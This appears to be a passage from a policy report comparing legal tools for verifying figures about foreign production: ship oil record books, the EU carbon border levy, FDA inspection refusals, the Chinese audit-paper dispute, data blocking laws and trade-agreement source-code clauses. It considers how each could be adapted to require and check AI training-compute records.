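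Other appeals courts have followed. The Third Circuit also rejected the possession argument in the case of Vastardis, an engineer, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel. In a 2024 Ninth Circuit case, Judge Mendoza described how the crew of the *MV Donald* dumped oily water on the high seas and covered it up in the book, much as the *Kriton*'s crew had done. The U.S. Coast Guard likewise says in its guidance that it doesn't matter where the false entry was made once the ship brings the book into American waters.

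Shipowners can still fairly object that the United States is using a paperwork offence to punish pollution it could not prosecute directly. But MARPOL requires each country to prohibit violations within its jurisdiction, and lets it either prosecute them or send the evidence to the flag state. A false record book in Port Neches is a violation within US jurisdiction, and the ship's owner chose to trade there.

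Prosecutors also have to charge the right person. In *United States of America v. Matthaios Fafalios*, Judge Jolly reversed a chief engineer's conviction for failing to maintain the book on another foreign ship, because the regulation makes the master or another person in charge of the ship responsible for maintaining it. *Jho* had not dealt with that point. Prosecutors can still charge an engineer with falsifying records or obstructing an investigation.

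### Paying the informant

The US pollution statute lets a court give up to half of a fine to the person whose information led to the conviction, and the same limit applies to civil penalties. Ionia's $4.9 million fine also covered crimes under other statutes, so the maximum reward would have been less than $2.45 million. Even a small share could equal many years of a junior engineer's pay.

A reward helps inspectors learn that a neat record book is false, which is the hardest part of these cases. But it may also lead a crew member to stay silent while the company could still stop the discharges, collect photographs for months, and report only on reaching an American port. In the worst case, an informant could help create the violation. The Coast Guard still has to find evidence that supports the informant's account, as it did on the *Pacific Ruby*.

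### What a compute law could copy

The format of the book would transfer most easily. A training cluster could have coded entries too, with a named manager signing each one.

| Code | What a ship's crew enters | Possible entry for a training cluster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C | Sludge in each tank every week, and every disposal | GPU-hours used by each project every week |
| D | Start, stop, quantity and method of a bilge-water discharge | Start, stop, number of chips and number format of a large job |
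| F | Time and reason for a failure of the filtering equipment | Time and reason for a gap in chip monitoring |
| H | Place, time, type and quantity of fuel taken on | Date, type and number of chips added |

Such a book would be short enough for an official to read, and it would preserve details that the EU's technical documentation can leave out. The developer could attach cloud bills, as a ship's master attaches waste receipts. Three years after the last entry may be too short a time to keep the book, because companies can sell a model or build on it for longer. The retention period could instead start on the day the developer withdraws the model.

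MARPOL's members agreed on one format for the oil record book and on one another's right to inspect it. No treaty does the same for training-compute logs. A single state could still require every developer that serves its market to keep a log in its own format. But if several states did this, the Brazilian developer from the earlier examples might have to keep several logs with different counting rules, and Brazil would have no duty to help anyone inspect them.

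A state could also adapt the offence in *Jho* by requiring every developer offering a model there to hold a compute record that is accurate, or at least not knowingly inaccurate, from the first day of sale. If the Brazilian developer recorded 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP while knowing the total was 1.2 × 10^26, it would commit the offence by offering the chatbot online to local customers, even though it had trained the model and written the record in São Paulo. Korean and American authorities could punish the false figure without first proving that the model passed the threshold, provided that the duty to keep the record began at a much lower level of compute.

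Proving that the developer knew could be difficult. An engineer who hides a hose knows its purpose, while a developer that assumed 33% utilisation when the chips averaged 40% may only have been careless. A law could follow the American approach, with criminal penalties for knowing violations and civil penalties for the rest. It should also name the responsible officer, to avoid the problem in *Fafalios*. And it would need to define how offences are counted, whether by days of operation or by customers, because an online service makes no port calls.

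A reward could reach an engineer in São Paulo who never travels with the model, although Brazilian employment or secrecy law might still make reporting risky. The reward would be worth little where fines are low. Half of the maximum fine would be about $10,000 in South Korea and $500,000 for one violation in California. The EU's maximum fine for the Brazilian developer would be about $27 million, or 3% of its $900 million revenue, so a half share could reach $13.5 million, which would probably be enough to persuade someone to risk a career.

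The physical part of a ship inspection has no real counterpart when a company serves a model from abroad. A ship brings its tanks, pipes, oil meter, log and engineers into port together, so an inspector can compare them in one afternoon. If a company runs a chatbot from Brazil, only the chatbot's answers reach the inspector's country. The scheduler log and chips stay in Brazil, so the inspector would need different methods to check whether the log is true.

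A state could adapt the bond that releases a detained ship to online services, which it can't detain. It could require a large foreign developer to deposit money, or find a local guarantor, before selling its first subscription. If the compute record later turned out to be false, a local court could order payment from the deposit or the guarantor.

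## The EU carbon border levy: checking a figure about foreign production

The EU charges steel importers for the greenhouse gases emitted in making the steel. An inspector at the port cannot check a coil's papers against the furnace that made it, as an inspector on a ship can check records against tanks and pipes. Two coils can be practically identical even if making one caused twice the emissions of the other, just as two model files of the same size can come from very different amounts of training. The levy is the closest existing match for training compute because officials need a figure about a process abroad that they cannot get by measuring the product.

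The levy is the European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM). *Regulation (EU) 2023/956* (2023) created it, and an amendment of October 2025 simplified it. It covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. EU producers of these goods have to hold allowances for their emissions under the EU Emissions Trading System (ETS). CBAM puts a similar cost on imports so that companies do not move production abroad to avoid the cost. Importers only had to report emissions until the end of 2025, but imports since 1 January 2026 carry a charge.

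### Who may import

Only an "authorised CBAM declarant" may import covered goods, and customs must refuse them from anyone else. To get this status, a company must be established in an EU country, have the money to meet its obligations and have no record of serious customs or tax offences. A recently founded company has to provide a bank guarantee for the charges it expects to owe. An importer based outside the EU has to work through a customs representative, who takes on the importer's duties. A company under EU jurisdiction is therefore always liable, even if the EU has no power over the steelmaker.

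Importers that bring in no more than 50 tonnes a year are exempt, unless the goods are electricity or hydrogen. An importer that exceeds the limit owes the charge on the whole year's imports, and authorities do not recognize artificial arrangements to split shipments among companies. The exemption is supposed to cover no more than 1% of emissions. Shanghai Metals Market's *EU keeps CBAM de minimis threshold unchanged* reports that the European Commission found in September 2026 that the exemption met this target, although the Commission did not publish the calculation.

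### From a plant's emissions to a tonne of steel

The importer has to declare the "embedded emissions" of each tonne. For a product made from one purchased material, the formula is:

E = (A + M · S) / Q

A is the emissions from the plant's production process, M the tonnes of purchased material, S the emissions per tonne of that material, and Q the tonnes of finished product. Suppose a mill in India rolls 1.05 million tonnes of purchased steel slab into 1 million tonnes of coil. Making the slab released 2.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2) per tonne of slab, and rolling it released another 95,000 tonnes in total. Together that is 2.3 million tonnes of CO2, or 2.3 tonnes per tonne of coil. For most steel products, emissions from generating the plant's electricity do not count.

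The slab is like the base model when a developer continues another company's training, because most of the total comes from an earlier stage and another company holds the records. The mill can use the slab producer's actual figure only if that producer measured its emissions properly. Otherwise it has to use the Commission's standard value.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2547* (2025) contains the detailed methods. Each plant writes a monitoring plan describing how it measures or calculates its emissions. A verifier can then check whether the plant followed its plan and whether the final number looks right.

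### Records at both ends

The importer has to keep the verifier's report, the plant's details, the emissions per tonne and the method used to calculate them. It must keep these records until the end of the fourth year after the year of its declaration. For coil imported in August 2026, the declaration is due by 30 September 2027, so the importer must keep the records until the end of 2031.

A foreign plant can choose to register with the Commission. A registered plant must keep the verifier's report and the underlying records for four years after the verification. The records must be detailed enough for a verifier to check the emissions figure and for officials to review it later. This duty is more useful than the AI Act's requirement to keep a file for ten years, because that file preserves a provider's documentation but not the logs behind it. In return for registering, the plant can have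 its emissions verified once and pass the result to all its European customers.

The Commission and national authorities can review a declaration for four years. They may carry out audits, including at the importer's premises, but the regulation gives them no right to enter the foreign steelworks. They may also compare the declared tonnage with customs data, which the Commission receives automatically.

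### The verifier's visit

Instead, a verifier enters the plant with the operator's consent. The verifier is a private company that a national accreditation body in the EU has approved for this work. It must approach the plant's figures with "professional scepticism" and can confirm them only if it has reasonable assurance that they contain no material errors.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2546* (2025) requires the verifier to visit the plant in person in the first year. The verifier may replace the next year's visit with a virtual one if it understands the plant well, can get all the information remotely and finds that nothing important has changed, such as the energy supply or the monitoring method. To skip a visit altogether, it also needs physical visits in two earlier reporting periods. The verifier may also visit virtually when extraordinary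 events outside the plant's control prevent travel. A plant that refuses entry cannot get its figures verified.

An error is material if it exceeds 5% of the emissions per tonne, alone or together with other errors. The verifier, who is from outside the company, judges the errors and can also treat a smaller one as material. The 5% does not include the uncertainty of the measuring instruments, so it is not directly comparable with the 30% margin for compute estimates under the EU's AI guidelines.

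The report gives the plant's total emissions, the output of each product and how the plant divided emissions among its products. It also covers emissions and energy unrelated to the exported goods. Without that information, a steelworks could make its exports appear to have low emissions by assigning most of its emissions to the steel it sells at home. A verifier checking one training run would similarly need to see the cluster's other jobs, because a developer could make the run look smaller by recording some of its chip time under another project.

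### What missing data cost

An importer with no verified figure uses a default value, which is the average emissions per tonne for that product in the exporting country, plus a mark-up. OPIS's *Provisional CBAM Calculation Values Pass Committee Vote* (2025) lists a mark-up of 10% for 2026, 20% for 2027 and 30% from 2028. If there are no reliable data for a country, the Commission uses the average of the ten exporting countries with the highest emissions per tonne for the product.

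The Commission deliberately set the default values high because, it said, CBAM would fail if importers could use defaults lower than their goods' actual emissions. The Norwegian site Europalov reproduces this reasoning in *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2025/2621* (2025). Luxembourg's government says in *CBAM certificates and price*, on environnement.public.lu, that the mark-up is meant to encourage the use of real values.

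The importer pays by buying certificates, one for each tonne of CO2 or the equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas. A certificate for imports from July to September 2026 costs €82.32, according to SteelOrbis' *EU CBAM certificate price rises to €82.32 for Q3 2026*. Because EU producers still receive some of their allowances free, the importer first deducts a benchmark multiplied by a factor that falls over time. Shanghai Metals Market's *What does CBAM add to a tonne of steel?*, which checked its default values against the Commission's data file, gives a benchmark of 1.370 tonnes per tonne of steel for hot-rolled coil from a blast furnace. Multiplying this by the 2026 factor of 97.5% gives a deduction of 1.336 tonnes.

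An importer using the default for Indian coil needs about 3.37 certificates per tonne. Before the deduction, the default is about 4.71 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of coil, or 4.28 without the mark-up. The table compares the default with verified figures from three mills.

| Basis for the declaration | CO2 per tonne of coil | Certificates per tonne | Cost per tonne |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verified, the mill in the example | 2.30 tonnes | 0.96 | €79 |
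| Verified, a mill at the Indian average | 4.28 tonnes | 2.94 | €242 |
| No verified data, so the default applies | 4.71 tonnes | 3.37 | €278 |
| Verified, an unusually dirty mill | 5.20 tonnes | 3.86 | €318 |

The table uses the same deduction throughout, but under the rules on free allowances published on EUR-Lex, the deduction for verified data depends on the plant's actual production process. The true costs could therefore differ somewhat.

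Verification would save the first mill's customer almost €2 million on 10,000 tonnes of coil. The customer can pay more for coil with a verified figure or buy from another mill, so the mill has a commercial reason to let a verifier inspect its plant and records. EU officials do not need to send the mill a demand or persuade an Indian court to enforce one.

The dirty mill has the opposite incentive, because the default is lower than its real emissions and verification would add about €40 to its customer's cost for each tonne. A higher mark-up reduces this problem. With a mark-up of 30%, the same Indian default would be about 5.56 tonnes, and the dirty mill would save its customer money by getting verified.

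Defaults based on origin also give traders a reason to hide where goods come from. Shanghai Metals Market's *SMM Launches Stainless Steel CBAM Calculator* puts the charge on one grade of Indonesian stainless steel at about €626 per tonne, compared with €322 for countries without a default value of their own. The Commission anticipated a similar problem with purchased materials such as slab, so a plant that cannot identify the country its slab came from must use the default value of the country with the highest emissions.

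An importer that surrenders too few certificates pays a penalty for each missing one and must still surrender the missing certificates. Authorities use default values to calculate how many it should have surrendered. If the shortfall comes from false information supplied by the plant or verifier, the authorities may reduce the penalty, but the importer remains liable. The importer therefore has good reason to be careful about the data it accepts.

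### The first year

No importer has yet paid the levy for 2026. Certificate sales are due to begin on 1 February 2027 (Silva, 2026, *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*). Member states will sell them on a shared platform run by the Commission, and importers must surrender the first ones by 30 September. It is therefore too early to tell how many plants will choose verification over defaults, or how often verifiers will find serious errors.

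Verifiers were already scarce in the summer. Shanghai Metals Market's *CBAM Costs Are Taking Effect, Verification Capacity Lags* described a bottleneck in July, and verifiers could not apply to join the Commission's registry until September. The Commission had expected something like this shortage, which was one of its reasons for starting with a low mark-up. A higher one would have been expensive for a clean plant that could not find a verifier.

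The default tables also contained mistakes. In July the Commission corrected values that its staff had miscopied while assembling the tables in a hurry (Europalov, *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/1740*, 2026). Some values for seven countries and territories, including Albania, Zambia and Zimbabwe, were missing, so importers had to use general values that were at least as high. The corrections apply retroactively, but importers did not need refunds because nobody had paid yet.

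The Commission also found weaknesses in its method for iron and steel, according to EUROMETAL's *EU Commission looks to update methodology for CBAM default values*. The method relies on international energy statistics that may contain errors, and its model does not cover a product's entire supply chain. The Commission must revise the default values by December 2027.

### Objections from exporters

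Exporters object to the cost even though the charge falls on the European importer. The Turkish newspaper Dünya, in *AB karbon faturasını artırdı*, notes that importers can pass the cost on through lower purchase prices or tougher contracts, or switch to a cleaner supplier. Turkey was the second-largest exporter of covered goods to the EU by weight between 2023 and 2025. The law firm O'Melveny warned in *How the EU's New Default Emissions Values Under CBAM Impact US Exporters* (2026) that American steelmakers may also face higher costs if they rely on default emissions values.

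The Commission has made some concessions on cost, including the 50-tonne exemption and the gradual mark-up. Importers can also deduct a carbon price the producer has already paid in its own country, but the detailed rules for this were still in draft in autumn 2026.

Several governments regard CBAM as discriminatory, and Russia began a World Trade Organization dispute over it in 2025. The complaint is easy to understand, because under the default values an importer without verified data pays about €278 per tonne for Indian coil but only €80 for Japanese coil. The EU answers that the charge matches what its own producers pay, and the European Commission's *Price of CBAM certificates* explains that the certificate price follows the price of ETS allowances for this reason. A clean Indian mill can also avoid being charged at the national average if it pays for a verifier. In the example, its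 customer would then pay €79, about the same as for Japanese coil whose mill has not paid for verification.

Britain's levy starts in January 2027 and will at first use one default emissions value per product, whatever the country of origin, according to SteelOrbis' *UK publishes illustrative CBAM rate and default emissions values* (2026). The government's guiding principle is that using a default should bring no advantage over actual data. For one type of hot-rolled coil, however, the default is 3.468 tonnes. A mill that emits 4.28 tonnes would be better off using the default than submitting verified data, so a single default for all countries weakens the incentive to disclose emissions in the countries where they are highest.

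The European Union's regulation binds officials to professional secrecy. Most of the registry is closed to the public, and a plant may keep even its name and location out of public view. These rules do less to protect the plant from its own customers, because an importer relying on actual emissions has to keep the verifier's report, which covers the plant's output, materials and energy flows. A steelmaker might reasonably not want a buyer to see those details while negotiating a price. A compute scheme could avoid this by having the verifier send the full report to the authority and give customers only a certificate.

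### A default for undocumented models

The CBAM rules do not cover AI, so applying them to training compute is an inference. In the simplest version, the law would presume that a model had exceeded the relevant threshold unless its developer produced a verified compute record.

This would change the position of the Canadian developer that told the EU its model had taken 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and then let its logs expire. Now, the Commission would have to show that the true figure was above 10^25 FLOP, or classify the model on other grounds. Under the presumption, the developer would have to meet the systemic-risk duties unless it could support its figure. Authorities in South Korea, California and New York would also benefit, because they would no longer have to establish a model's total training compute before asking for the safety documents that depend on it.

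A calculated default would be closer to CBAM and fairer than a flat presumption, which would be unreasonable for a small model that a university trained in a week. An official with the model file can count its parameters, P, and the law could set a deliberately high number of training tokens, D, for the formula 6 · P · D. If D were 40 trillion, a dense model would reach 10^25 FLOP at about 42 billion parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters would come to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so its developer would not need a verifier to stay below the threshold. The Canadian model, with 500 billion parameters, would come to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, more than 13 times the reported figure.

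Officials cannot count the parameters of a model that the developer offers only online. The law could treat such a model like slab of unknown origin and apply the highest default until the developer provides the missing information.

The EU's AI guidelines already contain a small default of this kind. It applies to companies that modify a model with systemic risk and cannot find out its original training compute. Their limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP instead of a third of the real figure. Most such models took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, so a company without the record usually gets a lower limit.

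The presumption would not encourage every developer to disclose. CBAM charges for each tonne of CO2, so almost any plant cleaner than the default gains from verification. The main AI duties instead start at a threshold, so a developer whose model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP would gain nothing by proving it to the EU. That matters little, because the duties would apply to it anyway. Developers slightly above the threshold are a greater concern. The presumption solves the problem of missing logs, but it gives these developers more reason to falsify records, because a false record would free them from the duties and a missing one would not.

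A presumed compute figure should also affect only which duties apply. Fining a developer on the basis of that figure would be unfair, because an honest developer may have lost its logs or trained its model before anyone had to keep them. The EU would probably need new legislation to use such a figure, because the AI Act's test depends on the computation the developer actually used.

### Verifiers, a standard and a point of entry

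None of the AI laws described above sets up accredited verifiers for training compute. CBAM could draw on companies that already verified emissions for the ETS, but there were still too few of them. An AI scheme would need far fewer verifiers, since few developers train models near the thresholds, but they would need unusual skills and access to very valuable secrets. They would also have to visit at the right time, because a training run may be over before they arrive, whereas a steelworks usually makes the same product in the same furnace year after year.

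Verifiers would also need an agreed method to check against. EU providers may choose their own way of estimating compute, and the guidelines do not specify how to count training steps lost in a crash. Two competent verifiers could therefore approve different totals from the same log. The Commission could prescribe a method under Article 53 of the AI Act, and could require a monitoring plan before a large run begins. If verification could limit all errors to 5%, a reported total of 9 × 10^24 FLOP would mean an actual total of at most about 9.5 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold.

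A calculated default also becomes less reliable as products get more complicated. CBAM has mostly excluded finished goods because their embedded emissions are harder to determine. The EU plans to add some from 2028, but S&P Global's *EU institutions split on scope of CBAM expansion* (2026) reports that the EU's institutions disagree about most of the list. Training compute would be at least as hard to determine for a delivery robot whose small model learned from a large one, because a default based on the small model's parameter count would leave out the compute used to train the large one.

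An online model has no customs declaration either, and CBAM relies on customs for the importer's name and the quantity of goods. But CBAM also covers electricity, which enters the EU over a cable and can't be held at the border by an officer, so a physical shipment is not essential. When a company reserves transmission capacity in advance, it counts as the authorised declarant, and the imports are measured at least hourly. A default value for emissions applies unless the importer can meet strict conditions for using actual emissions.

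For AI, the law could give that role to the developer's authorised representative, or to a European company that resells the model. It would have to make the representative liable for the figure, as an importer is under CBAM, and bar the developer from selling subscriptions without a representative. Enforcement would still be harder than for electricity, which crosses the border through a limited number of metered connections. A chatbot's answers travel over the same lines as other internet traffic, so authorities would have to find unregistered providers through their advertising, app-store listings or payments.

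## Refused and blocked inspections: medicines, audit papers and trade agreements

A steelworks that turns away a CBAM verifier has to accept the default value, which costs its customers money, but it can still sell to Europe. American law is harsher on foreign makers of medicine and food, letting officials bar imports of their products if they keep inspectors out.

### Medicines and food

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cannot force a foreign factory to admit its inspectors, so its inspections abroad depend on the owner's cooperation. In May 2025 it said it carried out about 3,000 foreign inspections a year in more than 90 countries, compared with about 12,000 at home. To make owners cooperate, Congress imposed penalties on their products. Under section 501(j) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2012 and extended to medical devices in 2017, a drug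 counts as "adulterated" if the factory's owner, operator or agent delays, denies or limits an inspection, or refuses entry. Section 801(a) lets the FDA refuse admission to an imported drug that appears to be adulterated, based on a sample or other evidence.

The FDA can refuse a shipment of imported tablets because the factory blocked an inspection, even if a laboratory finds the right dose in every tablet. A compute law would need the same power, since an official cannot make up for missing training records by testing the model.

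The FDA's *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device* (2024) gives examples of what the agency regards as obstruction. They include sending factory staff home and telling the investigator that nothing is being produced, or leaving the investigator in a conference room without the necessary documents. Not answering the telephone while people are plainly at work inside can count as a refusal. The guidance is not binding, and the agency accepts reasonable explanations, such as a closure for scheduled maintenance.

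Its examples on electronic records would apply to compute logs almost unchanged. A factory limits an inspection if it removes columns from a spreadsheet before handing it over, exports a report without all the data fields, or locks the file so that the investigator cannot sort or search it. A developer could limit an inspection in similar ways by leaving jobs marked "failed" out of a scheduler log, or by locking the file so that an inspector could not sort it by GPU-hours.

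Section 704(a)(4) lets the FDA request records before an inspection or instead of one. A records request is probably a better model for compute logs than a factory visit, because the log is already a file and the training run is usually over. A late or heavily redacted reply can count as delaying or limiting an inspection. The FDA allows more time if the records are stored elsewhere, need translating or are very large, as a log with 10 billion readings would be.

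The FDA's inspection power also does not cover financial data, prices or some research data, so a factory may black these out. A compute law should not copy these exclusions, because they could let a developer withhold its cloud bills and perhaps its records of abandoned experiments. A legislature could let developers hide the prices on a cloud bill but still require them to show the quantities.

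Section 501(j) mentions only the factory's owner, operator and agent. If a foreign government barred the inspectors, the owner might be able to offer that as a reasonable explanation. That explanation would not help a food factory, because under section 807(b), which GovInfo's *Inspection of foreign food facilities* reproduces, food "shall be refused admission" if either the owner or the foreign government refuses entry to American inspectors. An owner has refused if it does not permit the inspection within 24 hours of the request, or within another agreed period, according to Counsel Stack's *Inspection of foreign food facilities*. The FDA's first draft guidance on the section also treated withheld records and delays during a visit as possible refusals, as Daily Intake's *FDA Publishes Draft Guidance Concerning Refusal of Inspection* (2017) reported.

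The rule is hard on a cannery whose government is in a dispute with the United States. But it also means that a government cannot shield its exporters from inspection without losing them their American customers. The FDA does not need this pressure within the United States because, as it notes in its guidance on food, it can compel an inspection there.

Refusing a product can hurt the importing country too. The FDA has let in some medicines from factories under an import ban because patients would otherwise have gone without them. A government whose banks and hospitals relied on a foreign model would face similar pressure to keep it running during a dispute over its training log.

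### The dispute over Chinese audit papers

American regulators obtained audit records from China by threatening to halt U.S. trading in Chinese companies' shares. Like a chatbot, shares involve no physical shipment that could be refused at the border.

Companies that sell shares in the United States must publish accounts that an outside auditor has checked. The auditor keeps working papers that record what it checked and found. These papers support the accounts much as a compute log supports a FLOP figure. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect these auditors, including foreign ones. For years the PCAOB could not properly inspect audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. Chinese authorities cited state secrets and sovereignty, and a securities law in force since March 2020 forbids sending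 documents about securities business out of the country without official consent.

In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that employees had invented hundreds of millions of dollars in sales. The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act became law that December. Under the Act, the PCAOB must determine whether a foreign authority's position prevents it from fully inspecting or investigating audit firms, according to a notice in the US government's official journal (available through Justia, 2021). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, then identifies the companies that use those firms. The original Act required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares after three consecutive years without access. Congress cut this to two years in December 2022.

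The Act put pressure on auditors' clients. An auditor in Shanghai could not hand over its papers without breaking Chinese law, and a fine would not have changed that. But its clients needed American investors, and the Chinese government had reason to care about China's largest companies.

On 16 December 2021 the PCAOB determined that it lacked complete access in mainland China and Hong Kong. It signed an agreement with the Chinese authorities on 26 August 2022, according to the PCAOB's *All International Updates*. Its inspectors then chose two firms, KPMG Huazhen on the mainland and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, without consulting the Chinese government. They saw complete working papers, kept what they needed and interviewed staff directly, as the business news site TMTPost reported from the PCAOB's statement.

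The PCAOB withdrew its 2021 determinations on 15 December 2022, almost two years after the Act became law. It said the access was possible only because of the leverage Congress had created, according to Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces ‘complete access’ to audit papers of Chinese firms*. The agency had an interest in praising the law, but the timing supports its claim. The threat covered hundreds of companies but did not work on all of them. In August 2022 five large state-owned companies, including the oil producers PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. A developer with a very sensitive training log might make the same choice.

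Once it had the papers, the PCAOB found that the auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinions in all four of the KPMG Huazhen audits it reviewed and in three of the four at PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. It published these findings in its first reports, in May 2023. In July 2025 the PCAOB revoked the registration of Centurion ZD, a small Hong Kong firm, over its audit work for Luckin and two other companies. The firm and its only partner also agreed to pay $75,000, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day*.

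The PCAOB still has access to audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. In February 2026 it published a batch of inspection reports that included findings on Da Hua, a mainland firm, and BDO in Hong Kong. The same month the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, said the PCAOB's new members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement, according to Roland (2026), *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*. The PCAOB can make a new determination whenever access fails, according to its chair's 2022 statement, which Caproasia reproduced. But it needs inspectors to notice the failure, and Ellis (2026), in *It’s almost June*, describes significant budget cuts at the PCAOB and a much slower flow of inspection reports.

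A government could adapt the Act to AI by barring a developer from its market if the developer's home state blocked access to compute logs for a set period. Two years would be too long, since most models are obsolete by then. A small country would also struggle to pressure developers this way, because a developer can usually do without subscribers in, say, Luxembourg, whereas Chinese companies could not easily replace New York's investors.

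### Article 36 of China's Data Security Law

China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, extends the principle behind the audit dispute to data in general. Article 36, which lawyers would call a blocking law, forbids organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without approval from the Chinese authorities. The law defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form, which includes scheduler entries, chip readings and bills.

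Suppose a developer in Hangzhou trains a model on its own cluster and sells access in France, and the European Commission asks for the scheduler log under Article 91 of the AI Act. If the only copy is on a server in Hangzhou, the developer would probably need approval to send it. It could argue that the Commission is a regulator and not a law-enforcement body, but the Chinese term can also cover administrative agencies that enforce rules, so a cautious company would not rely on this argument. For serious breaches of Article 36, the Chinese authorities can fine a company up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and close the business or revoke its licences. The EU's maximum fine is larger, but the Chinese authorities can act directly against the developer's staff and buildings.

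Article 36 applies to data stored in China, so as written it does not cover a copy that is already in Dublin when the Commission asks for it. A law could therefore require foreign developers to lodge the log with their authorised representative as training proceeds, before any investigation begins. But Chinese rules on exporting "important data" may require a security assessment before the copy leaves, and the state-secrets law applies wherever the file goes. Chinese authorities could also treat the arrangement as a way around Article 36.

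It is less clear whether the article covers the compute total that a provider has to notify to the Commission. A developer that calculates a figure and files it to enter a market is not really answering a police request, and companies routinely send product information to foreign regulators. The underlying log looks much more like evidence, so the article is probably more likely to cover it.

In a 1987 case about a French blocking law, the US Supreme Court held that such laws do not take away an American court's power to order a party to produce documents. Courts weigh the foreign government's interest against the need for the evidence. A judge in California could therefore order the Hangzhou developer to produce its log and penalise it for refusing, even though Chinese officials could penalise it for complying.

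A deal like the audit agreement could allow inspection of compute logs, because Article 36 bans only transfers without approval. The two governments could arrange in advance for inspectors to read the logs at an agreed place, with officials from the home state present. The inspectors would need the terms that the PCAOB insisted on, which let them choose whom to inspect, see unredacted records and keep copies. Without an agreement, the importing state could treat the block as a refusal, as American food law does, or use a default figure in place of the missing log.

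### Source-code clauses in trade agreements

Trade agreements can also bar governments from demanding source code from foreign software companies. Article 19.16 of the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), quoted in Brookings' *United States International Trade Commission fact finding investigation*, prohibits each country from requiring "transfer of, or access to, source code" as a condition for import or sale. The ban covers software owned by a person of another member country, including algorithms expressed in the source code. Negotiators wanted to stop governments from using market access to extract trade secrets, a practice the United States had long complained of in China.

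Article 14.17 of the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), whose members include Japan, Canada, Mexico, Australia and the United Kingdom, contains a similar ban but does not mention algorithms. It applies only to "mass-market software" and products containing it, and excludes software used for critical infrastructure. A chatbot with millions of subscribers would probably count as mass-market software, but a model adapted for one bank probably would not.

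The Canadian developer from the earlier examples could invoke the USMCA clause in the United States and either clause in Mexico. The Brazilian and Chinese developers could not invoke either clause, because their countries belong to neither agreement.

Most of a compute log is neither source code nor an algorithm. Source code is the text in which programmers write a program, and the USMCA defines an algorithm as a defined sequence of steps for solving a problem or obtaining a result.

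| Item | Source code? | Algorithm expressed in source code? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total FLOP, token count, GPU-hours | No | No |
| Scheduler entries, chip readings, bills | No | No |
| Run settings | Sometimes, if engineers write them into the program | Possibly, if they set out a new training method |
| Training program | Yes | Yes |
| Saved model copies | Probably not, because they consist of numbers that nobody wrote | Probably not, for the same reason |

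A scheduler entry showing that a job used 20,000 chips from March to June is a result of running a program and does not contain the program's instructions. The USMCA protects an algorithm only as expressed in source code, so it would not cover a full log even if, as the developer might argue, the log reveals its training method.

Even the training program may fall outside the clauses, because they forbid demanding a program's source code only as a condition for importing or selling *that* software or products containing it. The Canadian developer sells a model, and the program that trained it stays in Montreal. A trade panel might reject this distinction because the model and the program are so closely connected. To avoid the argument, a state can ask for a separate list of the settings it needs (parameters, tokens per step, number format and whether the program recomputes intermediate results).

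Under an exception in the USMCA, regulators and courts may also require a company to preserve source code and make it available for a specific investigation, inspection, examination or proceeding, provided that they guard against unauthorised disclosure. The consumer group Public Citizen argues in its *Comment to USTR on USMCA Review* (2025) that this is too narrow, because officials may be unable to justify an investigation until they have seen the code, and so can act only after harm has occurred. The objection is fair for a rule that would make every developer file its code before a sale, but weaker for spot checks, because the exception lists inspections and examinations as well as investigations. An official who doubted one reported total could probably ask for that developer's training program.

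The CPTPP clause has no equivalent exception for investigations. It lets governments require changes to source code so that software complies with the law, and it lets courts order disclosure in patent disputes. A regulator that wanted to read the code would have to show that the demand was not a condition of sale, or rely on the agreement's general exceptions for protecting life and enforcing other laws.

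The USMCA rules could change. The digital chapter was legally unchanged as of 18 October 2026, but the *USMCA Joint Review Tracker*, kept by ICPA, an association of trade-compliance professionals, lists an AI side letter on source code and model weights among the possible outcomes of the current review. If the members extended the chapter's source-code protections to weights, a regulator might need a specific investigation before it could count a foreign model's parameters. A country planning a compute-record law would benefit from having training logs expressly excluded from any such letter.

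### World Trade Organization limits

Requirements that the source-code clauses allow can still conflict with WTO rules. The applicable rules depend on how the model is supplied. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade cover goods, such as the Brazilian developer's delivery robots. A chatbot run from São Paulo is more likely to be a service, covered by the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). WTO members have never agreed whether a download is a good or a service. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) notes that it is debatable whether existing trade law covers AI at all, but assumes that it does.

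Both general agreements limit discrimination. A country should not treat one member's products worse than another's, so a law that demanded logs only from Chinese developers would break the rules unless an exception applied. A country also should not favour its own products, so demanding logs from every foreign developer but no domestic one would break the rules too, at least for goods. For services, a country must treat foreigners no worse than locals only in the sectors it has opened.

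A rule worded the same for domestic and foreign developers may still treat them unequally. A developer in California can show an American inspector its log in an afternoon, while one in São Paulo may have to pay for an agent, translators and a second set of records. A regulator could reduce this difference by accepting an inspection that a competent Brazilian authority has already carried out.

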